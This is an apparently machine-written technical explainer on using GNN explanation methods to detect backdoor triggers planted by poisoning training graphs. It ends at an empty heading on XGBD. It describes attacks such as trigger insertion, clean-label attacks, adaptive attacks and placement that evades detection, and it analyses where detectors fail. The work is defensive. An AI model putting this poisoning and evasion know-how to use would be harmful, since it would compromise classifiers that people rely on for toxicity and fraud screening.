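# Using explanation methods to detect backdoor triggers in graph neural networks

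## Backdoored graph classifiers and the methods that explain their predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and predicts a label for the whole graph or for single nodes. GNNs are typically used to predict whether a molecule is toxic, a social-network account is fake or a Bitcoin transaction is fraudulent. An attacker can give a GNN a backdoor by planting a pattern, called the trigger, during training. The trigger then makes the GNN output a label the attacker chose, called the target label. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

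Explainers identify the edges, nodes or features that a model's prediction for one input depends on. Researchers first built them to understand and debug GNNs. Since about 2022, security researchers have also used them to detect backdoor triggers, because a prediction that depends almost entirely on one small subgraph may depend on a trigger.

### From a molecule to a label

Nitromethane, without its hydrogen atoms, can be drawn as a graph with four nodes and three edges. The carbon atom bonds to a nitrogen atom, which bonds to two oxygen atoms. Each node starts with a feature vector that records its element, such as (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen.

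A GNN updates these vectors in rounds, called layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer into three computations. The model computes a message for every pair of joined nodes, each node aggregates the messages from its neighbours, and an update step combines that aggregate with the node's own vector. Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, write the whole step compactly, with $h_v^l$ for the vector of node $v$ at layer $l$ and $N(v)$ for its neighbours:

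$$h_v^{l+1} = \sigma\big(a_v^l W^l\big), \qquad a_v^l = g^l\big(h_v^l, \{h_u^l : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

Here $g^l$ is the aggregation function, $W^l$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function.

If we drop the weights and the non-linearity to simplify the example, each node adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. After one layer the carbon's vector is (1, 1, 0), the nitrogen's is (1, 1, 2) and each oxygen's is (0, 1, 1), which includes nothing from the carbon yet. After a second layer each oxygen's vector is (1, 2, 3), and the leading 1 comes from the carbon two bonds away. In a model with $L$ layers, each node's vector can include information from nodes up to $L$ steps away.

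To make a prediction about the whole molecule, the network then merges the node vectors into one with a readout function, usually by adding or averaging them. In the example, the sum is (6, 10, 12). A final layer turns that vector into a probability for each label, such as "mutagenic" and "not mutagenic".

Graph classification uses a readout to predict one label for a whole graph, such as a molecule, so a trigger anywhere in the graph can affect that label. Node classification skips the readout and predicts a label for each node of one large graph, such as each account in a social network, so a trigger affects only the nodes near it. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) describes one node-level attack that aims to make the model assign the target class to every node within $K$ steps of the trigger, where $K$ is the number of layers.

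### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presented the first backdoor attack on GNNs, aimed at graph classification. The attacker controls some of the training graphs, for instance because the developer gathers data from the public. The attacker adds a trigger, which is a small subgraph, to those graphs and changes their labels to the target label. When the developer trains a model in the usual way, the model learns to associate the trigger with the target label because the altered graphs have little else in common. The attacker can then, for example, add the same trigger to the network around a fake account so that the model classifies the account as genuine.

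Every experiment of this kind uses a few common quantities. Trigger size is the number of nodes in the trigger, which papers often give as a fraction of the average number of nodes per graph. Trigger density is the number of edges in the trigger divided by the number of node pairs in it. Poisoning intensity, or injection ratio, is the share of training graphs that the attacker alters. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test graphs to which the classifier assigns the target label.

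On a Twitter dataset of 1,481 graphs, each the network around one account, Zhang and colleagues reached an ASR of 90% with a trigger 30% the size of the average graph. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by only 0.03. The average graph has 63 nodes, so the trigger had about 19, which is large enough to matter for defences that assume triggers are small.

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, note that a search for unusually dense subgraphs detected at most 13% of these triggers. Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that takes a majority vote over copies of the input with parts randomly removed. On Twitter, it cut the ASR by 0.39 when the trigger was 20% of the size of the average graph, but by less than 0.01 when the trigger was 30%.

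Later attacks moved away from pairing a fixed subgraph with a false label. Clean-label attacks leave the labels unchanged and add the trigger only to graphs that already belong to the target class. *Graph Neural Backdoor* describes the Graph Trojaning Attack, which trains a generator together with the model to tailor a trigger to each graph. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing node features alone was enough to plant a backdoor on some datasets. Other attackers have used explainers to decide where in the graph to put the trigger.

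### What a defender holds, and what there is to find

Papers on detection differ in what the defender can access, which makes their results hard to compare. Guan and colleagues give the defender only the training set, but allow any number of models to be trained on it. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, assume the defender has a deployed model and a small set of graphs known to be clean. Downer and colleagues assume the defender has the training graphs and a clean validation set.

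Clean graphs help a defender learn which scores are normal and set the detection threshold accordingly. They are also the most questionable item on the list, because someone who downloaded an entire dataset from an untrusted site has no obvious place to find a trustworthy sample of it. Guan and colleagues object to the assumption for roughly that reason.

The defender's task also varies. A defender who audits a training set for poisoned graphs before deployment has the data and time to compare graphs with one another, but the labels may be false. A defender who flags inputs during use must judge each graph alone, without its true label and perhaps while someone waits for an answer. A third task is to locate the trigger by identifying its nodes and edges, which would allow the defender to delete them and classify the rest of the graph. Jiang and Li try flagging inputs and then locating the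 trigger. Success at flagging does not guarantee success at locating, because an explanation that covers half of a trigger may be enough to raise a correct alarm, while deleting that half may leave enough of the trigger to work.

### Explainers that learn a mask

The detectors in this field draw on a handful of explainers, and GNNExplainer is the one that Downer and colleagues chose as the best established. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

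$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model does not change while the explainer runs, so $H(Y)$ is constant and the explainer only needs to find the subgraph for which the model's predicted label is least uncertain.

Trying every subgraph is out of the question. A molecule with 20 bonds already has more than a million subsets of edges. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight $m_e$ between 0 and 1 (together the weights form a mask) and looks for good weights by gradient descent. In the version for a single label $y$, with the usual penalties written out, it minimises

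$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A \odot m,\; X\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e H(m_e)$$

where $\Phi$ is the trained model and $A \odot m$ is the graph with every edge multiplied by its weight. The opening term is small when the masked graph still gets the label $y$. The middle term charges for every edge kept. The last one charges for indecision: an edge at weight 0.5 costs 0.69 before scaling by $\lambda_2$, an edge at 0.95 only 0.20, so weights drift towards 0 or 1. A second mask does the same for node features.

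*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the procedure that explainers of this family share. The explainer starts the mask from fixed or random values. It then repeatedly runs the model on the masked graph, computes the loss, and moves each mask weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Finally, it keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights as the explanatory subgraph.

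Two features of this design matter for security. First, the step from whole subgraphs to a single mask assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Ying and colleagues support it instead with experiments in which the search often ended in a good local minimum. Second, the mutual-information objective may not favour small explanations. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses this objective for an output that is a simple sum of contributions from neighbours, and finds that the optimum contains exactly the edges that push towards the label, however weakly. If this carries over to real models, explanations are small mainly because of the size penalty, which the user sets, so a compact explanation is weak evidence that the model itself relies on something compact.

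GNNExplainer also does not guarantee a connected subgraph when the model classifies whole graphs. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest connected component when the user expects the explanation to be connected, as with a chemical group.

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each graph. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, kept its objective but replaced the separate searches with one small neural network, trained once over many graphs. Their method, PGExplainer, works as follows:

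1. The model under study computes its final node vectors $\mathbf{z}$ for a graph.
2. For each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the explainer network reads $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$ and outputs a number $\omega_{ij}$. The higher the number, the likelier the edge belongs to the explanation.
3. Random noise $\epsilon$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, turns the number into an edge weight $\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$. A low temperature $\tau$ brings the weights close to 0 or 1 while still leaving a usable gradient.
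4. The model predicts on the weighted graph, and the explainer network adjusts its parameters so that this prediction matches the original one across all the graphs and several noise samples each.

After training, the shared network explains a new graph in a single pass. Luo and colleagues reported that it produced explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, with a relative gain of up to 24.7% in matching known explanations for graph classification. The network could be useful to a defender because it could learn to pick out a fixed trigger that recurs across poisoned graphs. However, it produces no node masks, so a detector that needs them requires another explanation method.

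### Searching subgraphs and adding up gradients

Masks score edges one by one, but a set of high-scoring edges may not matter as a group. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) score connected subgraphs instead. Their method, SubgraphX, builds a search tree with the whole graph at the root. Each branch removes one node and its edges, and if this disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest connected piece. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough. SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs down the tree repeatedly, 20 times in their experiments. At each fork, the search favors branches that have scored well so far and branches it has rarely tried. The explanation is the best-scoring subgraph at the end of a path.

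The score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Yuan and colleagues treat the candidate subgraph $G_i$ as one player and each remaining node as another. With $P$ for the set of players and $f(S)$ for the predicted probability when only the players in $S$ are present, the value is

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\Big(f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\Big)$$

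that is, the average difference the subgraph makes over all the company it could keep. Suppose there is just one other node, $a$. The model gives 0.10 with nobody present, 0.90 with the subgraph alone, 0.20 with $a$ alone and 0.95 with both. The subgraph adds 0.80 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes after $a$, so its Shapley value is 0.775. Because the number of combinations explodes in larger graphs, SubgraphX considers only nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph and samples 100 combinations. It represents an absent node by setting its features to zero and leaves the wiring in place, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure.

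SubgraphX is much slower than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, it took 77.8 seconds per graph, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer after 362 seconds of training. Removing SubgraphX's explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. These are 2021 timings on a single GPU, but the ratios suggest how the methods would compare in an audit. At those speeds, explaining 1,000 training graphs would take almost 22 hours with SubgraphX, four and a half hours with GNNExplainer, and under seven minutes with PGExplainer, including training. SubgraphX has the advantage of needing only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas learning a mask requires access to gradients.

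Integrated gradients is older than all of these and did not start out as a graph method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to divide a prediction $F(x)$ among the input features. The obvious candidate, the gradient at the input, can fail badly. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, although the output is 1 only because of $x$. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, move from it to the real input in a straight line, and add up the gradients on the way:

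$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-topped example, this gives $x$ a credit of exactly 1. In general, the credits add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral well enough. Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, using a baseline with all atom and atom-pair features set to zero. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score and unbonded pairs for -3%. The attributions also exposed a flaw in a related network. Atoms with quite different neighbours received the same credit because the network's design never fully mixed atom and bond information.

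Applying the same formula to edge weights from 0 to 1 gives each edge a score. The scores can be negative, so a detector has to rescale or threshold them before using them as a mask.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have each been proved to be the only method of their kind that satisfies certain axioms, yet the two can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show that for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, starting from zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a Shapley-type method splits it equally. They call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that each uniqueness proof for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Two sound explainers may therefore point a defender to different parts of the same graph.

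Real data rarely shows which explanation method is right. One standard test is MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer marked a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues criticized GNNExplainer for marking the ring, because carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. A year later, Yuan and colleagues praised SubgraphX for finding carbon rings. The two earlier papers used a version of MUTAG with 4,337 molecules, while Yuan and colleagues used one with 188, so scores from the two sets are not comparable. With a planted trigger, the experimenter at least knows which edges came from the attacker, though not whether the model uses all of them.

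### Necessary and sufficient subgraphs

Given an explanatory subgraph, there are two ways to test it against the model. Take it out and see whether the prediction collapses, which tells whether the subgraph is necessary. Or keep only the subgraph, throw away the rest and see whether the prediction survives, which tells whether it is sufficient. With $f(\cdot)_y$ for the predicted probability of the original label $y$, Jiang and Li's two measures for a single graph are

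$$\text{Fidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G \setminus G_S)_y, \qquad \text{Infidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G_S)_y$$

High fidelity means that a subgraph is necessary for the prediction, and low infidelity means that it is sufficient. Many papers call these measures Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. If a model gives a molecule 0.90 for "mutagenic", 0.20 without the NO₂ group and 0.85 for the NO₂ group alone, fidelity is 0.70 (0.90 − 0.20) and infidelity is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). Jiang and Li's detection score, the explainability score, is fidelity minus infidelity. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the harmonic mean of fidelity and one minus infidelity, which is 0.81 in this example.

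The tests for sufficiency and necessity can give different results. A molecule with two NO₂ groups may keep its label when either one is removed, so each group is sufficient but not necessary. The same would be true of a graph that contains two copies of its trigger, and a detector that relies on fidelity alone could classify it as clean.

The scores also depend on the mask's cut-off and on whether they measure changes in probability or accuracy. A learned mask gives edges fractional values, so researchers must choose a cut-off to decide which edges belong to the subgraph. Larger subgraphs tend to be more sufficient, and the whole graph has an infidelity of zero. Comparisons therefore hold sparsity, the share of the graph left out of the explanation, at the same level for all methods. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*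 (2026) still follows this protocol. Some papers measure the change in accuracy, but *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the probability version more sensitive. With two labels, for example, a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 does not change the prediction, so accuracy stays the same.

A deeper problem is that both tests give the model graphs unlike any in its training data. When the probability drops after a removal, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unusual structure of the remaining graph. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images in 2017. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) examined it for graphs and found that the usual fidelity measures often fail to match a formal definition of a good explanation, because removing subgraphs shifts the distribution of inputs. This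 adds noise to the fidelity scores that a detector uses, since a clean graph may score high only because the removal left a fragment the model cannot handle.

### The shared hypothesis

Explanation-based detection assumes that a backdoored model relies on a small part of the graph, the trigger, when it classifies a triggered graph, but on many parts when it classifies a clean one. Guan and colleagues describe attribution in a poisoned graph as concentrated, so that the explanatory subgraph alone gets nearly the same prediction score as the whole graph. In a clean graph, attribution is dispersed, and parts outside the explanatory subgraph still contribute. Jiang and Li expect explanations of triggered graphs to have higher fidelity and lower infidelity than those of clean graphs.

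The guess is plausible, because an attacker needs a pattern strong enough to override everything else in the graph. But it can be wrong about both clean and backdoored predictions. Explanations of clean predictions are sometimes concentrated too. If NO₂ is what makes a molecule mutagenic, a clean model may base its prediction on those three atoms, and the explanation will look like that of a backdoored prediction. In some synthetic datasets used to test explainers, the label depends only on whether a five-node "house" or a five-node ring is attached to a random graph.

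The influence on a triggered prediction can be spread over many edges. Jiang and Li consider a graph of 100 edges in which 80 belong to the trigger, so the influence is divided among those 80 and none stands out. A trigger in the node features may leave no distinctive edges to find. Even where the hypothesis holds for the model, the trigger will go unnoticed unless the explainer recovers it.

### Scoring a detector

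Most published results are given as accuracy, F1 or AUC. Accuracy is the share of graphs that the detector judges correctly. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned graphs that are flagged). It equals $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of poisoned graphs flagged, $FP$ the number of clean graphs flagged and $FN$ the number of poisoned graphs missed. For a detector that gives each graph a score, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random poisoned graph scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half.

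Downer and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on accuracy, which overstates a detector's performance when most graphs are clean. The table uses simple arithmetic to show by how much, comparing two useless detectors with a decent one that catches 80% of poisoned graphs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones.

| Detector | Poisoned share | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 10% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
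| Flags everything | 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Flags nothing | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(Strictly, the F1 of a detector that flags nothing involves a division by zero in its precision. The usual convention sets it to 0.)

When 10% of graphs are poisoned, the detector that flags nothing beats the decent one on accuracy. F1 corrects this, but it also depends on how common poisoned graphs are. The decent detector is equally good in both halves of the table, yet its F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.84 because the share of poisoned graphs is higher. If half the test set is poisoned, an F1 of 0.67 is no better than flagging every graph. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. If a paper scores clean graphs instead, the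 detector that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0.95 at 10% poisoning.

AUC does not depend on the share of poisoned graphs, which makes it the safest of the three for comparing papers. Jiang and Li's two error rates do not depend on it either. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered graphs that the detector accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean graphs that it rejects. But AUC measures how well a detector ranks graphs, and a defender also has to choose a threshold. This is routine with clean graphs to calibrate on, but a defender who has only a suspect training set may not know where to set the threshold, even if the AUC is high.

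## A detector based on how much one subgraph decides the prediction

Jiang and Li presented their detector in 2022 as the first defence against backdoors in GNNs. It checks graphs one at a time as they reach a deployed model. It finds the edges that matter most to the model's prediction and tests how far those edges alone determine it. If they determine the prediction more fully than the most important edges do in any graph the defender knows to be clean, the detector raises an alarm. It then tries to repair the graph by deleting those edges and running the model again on the rest.

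### From edge scores to an alarm

The detector first uses integrated gradients to score each edge's contribution to the predicted label. Jiang and Li computed these scores with Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch models.

The detector then turns the scores into a hard mask, which marks each edge as important (1) or unimportant (0). This requires a decision about how many edges to mark. If the detector marks too few, part of a large trigger survives the deletion. If it marks too many, the deletion damages the clean graph around a small trigger. The defender does not know the trigger's size, so Jiang and Li estimate it from the spread of the scores. They measure the spread with the coefficient of variation and control the number of marked edges through the sparsity:

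$$c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|m|}{|M|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\mu$ is their mean, $|m|$ is the number of marked edges and $|M|$ is the number of edges in the graph. A large trigger spreads its influence over many edges, which leaves their scores close together and makes $c_v$ low, so the detector marks many edges when $c_v$ is low. Jiang and Li use $c_v$ in place of the sparsity and keep it between 0 and 1, but they give no formula for limiting it to that range. In a graph of 50 edges with a $c_v$ of 0.8, the detector would mark the 10 edges with the highest scores.

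An invented example shows how rough this rule is. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, and every trigger edge scores 0.9 while every other edge scores 0.3. With 80 trigger edges, $c_v$ is 0.31 and the detector marks 69 edges. With 10 trigger edges, $c_v$ is 0.50 and it marks 50. With a single trigger edge, $c_v$ drops to 0.20 and it marks about 80, because one outlier barely affects the standard deviation. With these scores, the rule marks fewer edges for smaller triggers, as intended, only while the trigger covers more than a quarter of the edges. Marking too many edges barely harms the alarm, since the marked set still contains the trigger, but the repair then removes much of the real graph.

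Once it has a mask, the detector runs the model on the marked edges alone and on the graph without them, and computes the explainability score (ES):

$$\text{ES}(G) = \text{Fidelity} - \text{Infidelity} = f(G_S)_y - f(G \setminus G_S)_y$$

The prediction for the whole graph appears in both fidelity and infidelity, so it cancels out. ES is therefore the probability of the predicted label given only the marked edges, minus its probability given the rest of the graph. It can range from -1 to 1.

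In an invented example, the model gives a clean graph's predicted label a probability of 0.90. This falls to 0.75 without the marked subgraph and to 0.65 with the subgraph alone, so fidelity is 0.15, infidelity is 0.25 and ES is -0.10. For a triggered graph, the model gives the target label a probability of 0.98. This falls to 0.10 without the subgraph but only to 0.97 with the subgraph alone, so fidelity is 0.88, infidelity is 0.01 and ES is 0.87.

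The detection threshold is the highest ES in a small validation set of clean graphs. If the threshold is 0.40, the detector leaves the clean graph unchanged and flags the triggered one. It then deletes the marked edges, which lowers the model's probability for the target label to 0.10, so the attack fails.

### Results on molecules and Bitcoin transactions

Jiang and Li tested the detector on AIDS (molecules labelled by whether they are active against HIV), MUTAG and a network of Bitcoin transactions labelled legitimate or illicit. They used two GNN designs, GraphConv and GIN, and varied the trigger's size and density and the share of poisoned training graphs. In one MUTAG setting, with 5% of the training graphs poisoned and a trigger of density 0.8 that was 20% of the size of the average graph (about four atoms), the defence cut the ASR from 0.77 to 0.05. In some other settings the ASR fell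 to 0. On AIDS, with a trigger of the same relative size, accuracy on clean graphs fell by 0.04.

These figures measure detection and repair together. Jiang and Li state that the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both low, but the results they quote are ASR and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can hide false alarms, because a false alarm doesn't lower it if the repaired graph keeps its label. They expect this to be common, since a clean prediction usually depends on many edges together and can stay the same when a few are removed.

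That may be true of the average clean graph, but the clean graphs that the detector flags are those with the highest ES. The repaired graph is $G \setminus G_S$, which the detector already used to compute ES. Since no probability exceeds 1, the original label's probability after the repair is at most 1 - ES. In a task with two labels, deleting the marked edges therefore changes the predicted label of any graph with an ES above 0.5. The defender wants this change for a triggered graph, but it causes an error on any clean graph that the model had classified correctly.

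Most of the triggered graphs that escaped detection were sparse. Jiang and Li explain that deleting any edge from a sparse graph harms the prediction, so the trigger's edges no longer stand out. A very small graph may also consist mostly of the trigger. This is a serious weakness for a detector tested on molecules. The average AIDS graph has about 16 nodes and 16 edges, and the average MUTAG graph has 18 nodes and 20 edges.

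Model size also mattered. With 4,611 parameters, the model reached its best clean accuracy while the ASR was still low, so a developer who stopped training at epoch 50 would have almost completely prevented the attack. With 27,973 parameters, the ASR rose quickly and peaked at almost the same time as clean accuracy. Jiang and Li suggest that future defences could use a model just large enough for the clean task. The result also implies that a trigger the model has learned only weakly may get a low ES, although such a trigger would succeed less often.

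### Natural motifs and duplicate triggers

A clean prediction that depends on one natural motif, such as an NO₂ group, also gets a high ES. Suppose the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 for a whole molecule, 0.15 without its only NO₂ group and 0.93 for the group alone, so ES is 0.78. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector raises a false alarm and deletes the group, and the model then classifies the molecule as harmless. In toxicity screening, classifying a mutagenic molecule as harmless is a worse mistake than classifying a harmless one as mutagenic.

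If the validation set contains similar molecules, the threshold rises to about 0.78 and the false alarm may disappear. But triggered graphs that score below 0.78 then pass as well. No threshold can separate natural motifs from triggers where their scores overlap.

A graph with two copies of its trigger causes the opposite failure, and including infidelity in the score does not prevent it. If the mask covers only one copy, the model might give the target label 0.98 for the whole graph, 0.97 for that copy alone and 0.96 for the rest of the graph. Infidelity is very low at 0.01, but fidelity is only 0.02, so ES is 0.01 and the graph passes. Even if another check flagged the graph, deleting the covered copy would leave a working trigger behind.

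A mask that covered both copies would solve the problem, but explainers do not reliably produce one. In *E-SAGE*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) also used integrated gradients, to defend node classifiers. They found that a single round of pruning failed against an attack that inserts several subgraphs around one node, because some of the attacker's edges made others look unimportant. Their method therefore deletes only the most important edge each time and reruns the explainer after each deletion. It stops when the top score falls below a threshold or the number of deletions reaches about a quarter of the node's degree.

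E-SAGE also needs no clean graphs. It calculates the threshold from the number of edges at the node, which gives about 0.78 for a node with one edge and 0.45 for a node with ten. Against a backdoor attack designed to survive simpler pruning, it cut the ASR from 80% to 6% on the Cora dataset and from 98% to 0.1% on Flickr. It also lowered the ASR when the attacker attached two or three triggers to the same node. On a clean model, accuracy again fell on sparse data, dropping from 82.9% to 77.7% on Cora, where the average node has 3.9 edges. It did not change on Flickr, where the average node has 10.1.

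ES can also mislead because the model has to classify fragments unlike its training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* applies the same difference between fidelity and infidelity to a synthetic graph whose label depends on a known motif. The correct explanation scored 0.024, while an altered explanation with no information about the label scored 0.042. The ranking is wrong, although both values are close to zero and this is a single graph. The paper's revised measure gave the correct explanation 0.167 and the altered one -0.095.

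### A threshold set by one graph

Using the highest clean score as the threshold makes the expected false alarm rate easy to estimate. If the $n$ validation graphs are a random sample of the clean graphs the model will encounter, the next clean graph is as likely as any of them to have the highest ES of all $n + 1$, so the expected rate is about $1/(n+1)$, or 2% with 50 validation graphs and 5% with 20.

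However, this method limits only false alarms. Adding clean graphs to the validation set can raise the threshold but never lower it, so a defender who uses more of them may miss more triggers. A single unusual graph can also raise the threshold enough to hide a trigger. If 49 validation graphs score below 0.30 and one scores 0.90, the triggered graph in the earlier example, which scores 0.87, goes undetected. A triggered graph that gets into the validation set by mistake can do the same. Its score becomes the threshold unless a clean graph scores higher, so other graphs with the same kind of trigger have at best an even chance of being detected.

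A percentile threshold is less sensitive to outliers. Downer and colleagues, whose detector combines ES with six other measurements, set each threshold at the 75th percentile of the clean scores (or the 25th, where low values are suspicious). When they moved the thresholds to the most extreme clean scores, average F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.389 on random triggers and from 0.797 to 0.075 on triggers that the attacker had placed on nodes of low importance. These results are for the combined detector, not ES alone. The percentile threshold does produce more false alarms, since by definition a quarter of clean graphs exceed the 75th percentile of any one measurement.

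### Later retests

Two later groups used the detector as a baseline and got much weaker results. In 2023, Guan and colleagues compared it with their own method, XGBD, at finding poisoned graphs in a training set where they had poisoned 10% of the graphs. The table gives the AUC for each attack, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Random trigger | Trigger placed on the most important nodes | Trigger tailored to each graph |
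|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.61 (0.44) | 0.65 (0.60) | 0.66 (0.64) |
| AIDS | 0.62 (0.88) | 0.63 (0.91) | 0.60 (0.87) |
| ENZYMES | 0.63 (0.92) | 0.58 (0.91) | 0.54 (0.76) |

All nine AUCs are closer to 0.50, the value expected from random scores, than to a perfect 1. The scores ranked the graphs poorly, and the use of a single clean maximum as the threshold cannot explain this because AUC does not depend on the threshold. The higher accuracies are not evidence of detection either, since flagging no graphs would give an accuracy of 0.90.

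In the random-trigger test on MUTAG, the detector's accuracy was only 0.44, although the trigger size and density were the same as in the test where Jiang and Li cut the ASR to 0.05. Missed triggers can account for at most 10 percentage points of the error, so the detector must have flagged at least half of the clean graphs. A threshold set at the highest clean validation score should flag far fewer if the validation set is representative. Guan and colleagues took their validation graphs from the test set, so the model had trained on the graphs under inspection but not on the validation graphs. This difference may have shifted the scores.

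Downer and colleagues tested ES on six datasets and a wider range of attacks. Their motif attack uses common patterns of three or four nodes as triggers, and TRAP uses gradients from a substitute model to choose small changes for each graph. They designed the adaptive attack to evade their detector.

| Attack | Average F1 of ES | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | 0.537 | 0.421 (MUTAG) | 0.814 (IMDB-MULTI) |
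| Clean-label | 0.506 | 0.365 (IMDB-BINARY) | 0.635 (DBLP) |
| Motif | 0.286 | 0.165 (DBLP) | 0.442 (AIDS) |
| TRAP | 0.617 | 0.031 (MUTAG) | 0.875 (IMDB-MULTI) |
| Low-importance placement | 0.569 | 0.335 (MUTAG) | 0.867 (IMDB-MULTI) |
| Adaptive | 0.569 | 0.475 (IMDB-BINARY) | 0.693 (AIDS) |

The F1 of 0.537 for ES on random triggers is probably lower than flagging every graph would have scored. The accuracy figures of Downer and colleagues suggest that nearly half of the graphs they scored carried a trigger, although the attack poisoned only 20% of the training graphs. At its strictest setting, their combined detector caught almost none of the random triggers, with an average F1 of 0.029, yet its accuracy was only 0.532. A detector that flags almost nothing has an accuracy close to the share of clean graphs. If they scored ES on the same graphs, flagging everything would have given an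 F1 of about 0.64, compared with 0.33 if 20% of the graphs had carried a trigger. ES may still have been useful if it raised few false alarms, since a detector that caught 37% of the triggers without any false alarms would also score about 0.54.

ES did best on IMDB-MULTI, which contains dense networks of film actors with about five edges per node, and often did worst on the sparse molecules of MUTAG. This partly fits the failures Jiang and Li reported on sparse graphs. Density cannot be the whole explanation, because IMDB-BINARY is almost as dense and ES scored only 0.435 there on random triggers. Against TRAP, however, ES alone beat the combined detector on both IMDB datasets.

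Neither retest used the detector exactly as published. Both used GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li used integrated gradients. Guan and colleagues mistakenly describe GNNExplainer as the original setting. Downer and colleagues also changed the score by defining fidelity and infidelity as absolute changes in the distance between the model's output and the graph's label. If the model gives the target label 0.99 on the trigger alone but 0.80 on the whole graph, infidelity in the original formula is -0.19, which raises ES. The absolute value makes infidelity positive, which lowers ES for a graph that should look especially suspicious.

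It is unclear how much of the gap these changes explain. E-SAGE's results suggest that integrated gradients can find inserted edges well, at least in node classification. But Downer and colleagues also inspected explanations from Captum, the library Jiang and Li had used, and found them about as inconsistent at isolating triggers as GNNExplainer's.

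## XGBD: finding poisoned training graphs by the loss on their explanations

Jiang and Li's detector needs clean graphs to set its threshold. Guan and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with XGBD (Explanation-Guided Backdoor Detection), which they presented at the ECAI conference in 2023. XGBD trains a model on the suspect training graphs and uses an explainer to cut each graph down to a small subgraph. If the model still predicts the graph's label almost perfectly from that subgraph, XGBD flags the graph.

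### The low-loss method

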